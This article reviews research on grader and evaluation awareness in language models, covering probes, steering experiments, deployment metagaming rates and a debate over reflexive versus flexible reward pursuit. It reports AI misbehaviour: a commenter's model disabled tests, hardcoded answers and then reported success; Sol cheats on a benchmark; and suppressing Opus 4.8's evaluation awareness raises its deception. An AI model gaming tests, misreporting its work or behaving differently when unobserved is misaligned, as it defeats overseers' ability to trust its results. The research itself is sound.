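Probe readings were higher in the environments that were easy to exploit and, within those, in the transcripts where the language tool had found grader awareness. The probes used the same 50 points as the tool but didn't need a language model to interpret the activations, so this agreement makes it less likely that the tool had made up its descriptions. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, found nothing. Anthropic suspects that grader awareness is too complex for the features it had, or that its procedure for interpreting them wasn't good enough.

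Grader awareness grew over training in the environments that were easy to exploit, much as reasoning about reward grew in o3. Nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines not in the task also showed a rise, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the tool that read activations.

### What suppressing the representation changed

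Weakening the grader directions while the model worked mainly changed how it presented its work. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. The fall in reward mentioned earlier was largest for the direction built from the most specific prompt, which was about using a style that exploits a language-model judge. The researchers kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely suffered. The content of the solutions seemed mostly unchanged, though the researchers didn't measure this.

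This is causal evidence that a representation of grading affects behaviour. But the behaviour was a set of mannerisms that the graders apparently liked, and Anthropic doubts they were desirable. It saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the representation. A more serious worry is that awareness of graders teaches a model to exploit any measure of success against the spirit of the task. Anthropic has no direct evidence on this, and suggests testing it by strengthening the representation and checking whether hacking increases.

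Suppressing a related representation in Opus 4.8, evaluation awareness (the model's sense that it is being tested), had more troubling effects. The model deceived people unprompted more often, cooperated more with misuse, and left out more important information. It often identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its final answer. But the steering also degraded the model's output. Steering with directions from unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station, also increased misaligned behaviour, though usually by less, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the network. Anthropic tentatively concluded that believing it was in a test made the model modestly more honest and thorough.

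### Grader awareness outside training

Anthropic then applied the same tool to transcripts of internal users coding with its model and found little grader awareness. Some feature of the training environments was triggering that awareness, and internal users' requests mostly lacked it.

To find out what was causing the mannerisms, the researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The mannerisms became less common and the training reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. If awareness were the only cause, the mannerisms should also have dropped only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore have been eliciting them too, perhaps because the model had learned to write that way whenever a task looked a certain way.

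Opus 4.8's activations also differed between tests and real use. Anthropic built simulated coding sessions from its employees' real ones and used probes for evaluation awareness to compare them with actual sessions. About 30% of the simulated sessions scored at or below the median real session, when about half would have if the probes had responded the same way to both. Less realistic tests activated the probes much more strongly.

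Written reasoning from OpenAI's products also contains few references to grading. A monitor and human reviewers identified metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI cautions that the rates aren't comparable between models, and the first counts conversations while the second counts turns. The model did not show that it knew it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

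These figures are probably too low because they leave out anything the model didn't write down. The reviewers removed false alarms but couldn't add cases the monitor had missed.

The rates in ordinary use are still far lower than most of those on alignment tests. On two of the tests described earlier, the production version of o3 still metagamed in more than half of its answers, although it had almost stopped doing so on the log-falsification test. Researchers designed those tests to put the model under pressure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary use. A fair comparison would give the same model the same kind of request in both settings.

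Rare cases could still matter. OpenAI gives the example of a model working under strict rules about keeping data, which might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions and so misbehave. Developers could also accidentally make the problem worse if they turn each kind of misbehaviour they catch in use into a new test and train until the model passes, because this may favour a model that is good at working out when someone is watching.

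### Would points in a prompt activate the same representation?

Neither system card tests this. How Anthropic built its probes suggests that the answer would depend on the wording. The probe directions came from sentences saying that someone would grade the Assistant's code, so a user who writes "I will grade your answer" should raise the probe's reading somewhat. That might mean only that the model understood the sentence. The same could be true of the attention heads that Song and colleagues found responding to written rewards in Qwen3-32B.

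Researchers could find a better direction by taking training episodes whose prompts never mention grading and comparing those in which the tool detected grader awareness with those in which it didn't. They could then run the suppression test described earlier, comparing an offer of 10 points for giving up with an offer of 10 biscuits and with a plain statement that giving up is fine. But the mannerisms suggest that suppressing a direction can remove a habit that merely accompanied grading, so even if the model then refused only the points, that wouldn't show that it had wanted them.

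### Habits or pursuit?

The 2026 post that separated reward-instilled reflexes from flexible reward-pursuit also suggests why a model might cheat more on tests than in ordinary use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, couldn't give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one of its benchmarks because the model cheated so much. The post's author used Sol almost every day and hardly ever saw it cheat. Many of those sessions were discussions of software design, with no answer key to find, but Sol also didn't alter the tests when it wrote code. A model that tried to earn a grade in every conversation would waste most of its effort looking for a grader that didn't exist. The author therefore suspects that models recognise "graded episodes", tasks that look like training exercises or benchmarks, and pursue the score mainly there.

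One can tell a reflex from the pursuit of a goal by changing the evidence and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. If every training environment had the same security hole, a model could learn one command that exploits it and then run that command pointlessly on its users' machines. Getting into an unfamiliar system takes more flexibility, because the model has to notice what failed and try something else. The author counts Fable 5's mannerisms as reflexes because they usually persist after a user explains why they are irritating.

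On this view, Anthropic's steering result isn't evidence that the model pursues reward, because the model stopped its old way of pleasing the judge without finding a new one. Contrastive training on invented documents could test this more directly, by teaching one copy of Fable 5 that its grader penalises announcements of obedience and another that the grader rewards them. Both copies would keep making the announcements if they were a reflex, but the first would stop if the model were pursuing reward.

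Models seem to pursue scores flexibly when they are being evaluated. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents it had investigated seemed mainly to want to learn how they were being scored.

The author also describes an informal experiment with scores in prompts. When Claude models were asked to raise a score, they found solutions that scored well but missed the point. When the author instead gave them the judge's scoring guide as a description of what was wanted, and asked them to use their own judgement, the results were much better, though they perhaps scored slightly lower. A visible score might therefore make ordinary use resemble a graded episode. But keeping the highest-scoring of many attempts will favor those that exploit flaws in the measure, even if the system producing them isn't trying to raise the score. The description also told the models more clearly what the author wanted,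 which may explain some of the improvement.

Schoen thought the post was empirically wrong, citing the o3 checkpoint experiments mentioned earlier and users' regular reports of reward hacking in mundane coding work, including an account published by Redwood Research. Schoen added that nobody was claiming that models hack all the time. Schoen also disputed that good behaviour in design discussions must have generalised from training on tasks with checkable answers. Developers probably also train on scores from language models that follow written guides, and those scores could reward good design directly.

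The author replied that the post claimed only that behaviour depends on context, which Schoen considered far weaker than the impression the post gave. On metagaming, the author objected that what counts as outside a scenario depends on what its writer intended. For example, one user may want a coding agent to consider how someone will check its work, and another may not. Schoen agreed that the concept was loose but thought some cases were clear, such as a model worrying about a monitor that its task never mentioned. The objection also applies to OpenAI's rates from ordinary use, because its reviewers had to judge what counted as outside a scenario.

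Much of the dispute arises because the two sides draw on different settings. Højmark and colleagues used short coding exercises and alignment tests, which look like graded episodes. Their results are good evidence of flexible pursuit in those settings but don't settle what happens in a long conversation with a user. Reports from everyday coding are closer to ordinary use, but they vary. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described frequent problems, but he often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks, and he expected people who work closely with a model on typical tasks to see fewer.

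A commenter on the post suggested that this was the real difference. The commenter had left a model looping until a few hundred tests passed, and returned to a message reporting success. The model had disabled 15 tests as impossible and written the expected answers for 10 others directly into the program. A loop with a pass mark resembles a training episode, but this one was also long, difficult and unsupervised, and any of these features might have been enough to cause the behavior.

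Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same tasks with and without a visible score, and with and without a person checking in. If the score increases cheating even when someone is checking, that would support the author's idea of graded episodes. If cheating depends only on whether anyone checks in, supervision may be the important difference between training and use, and adding points to a prompt would change little.
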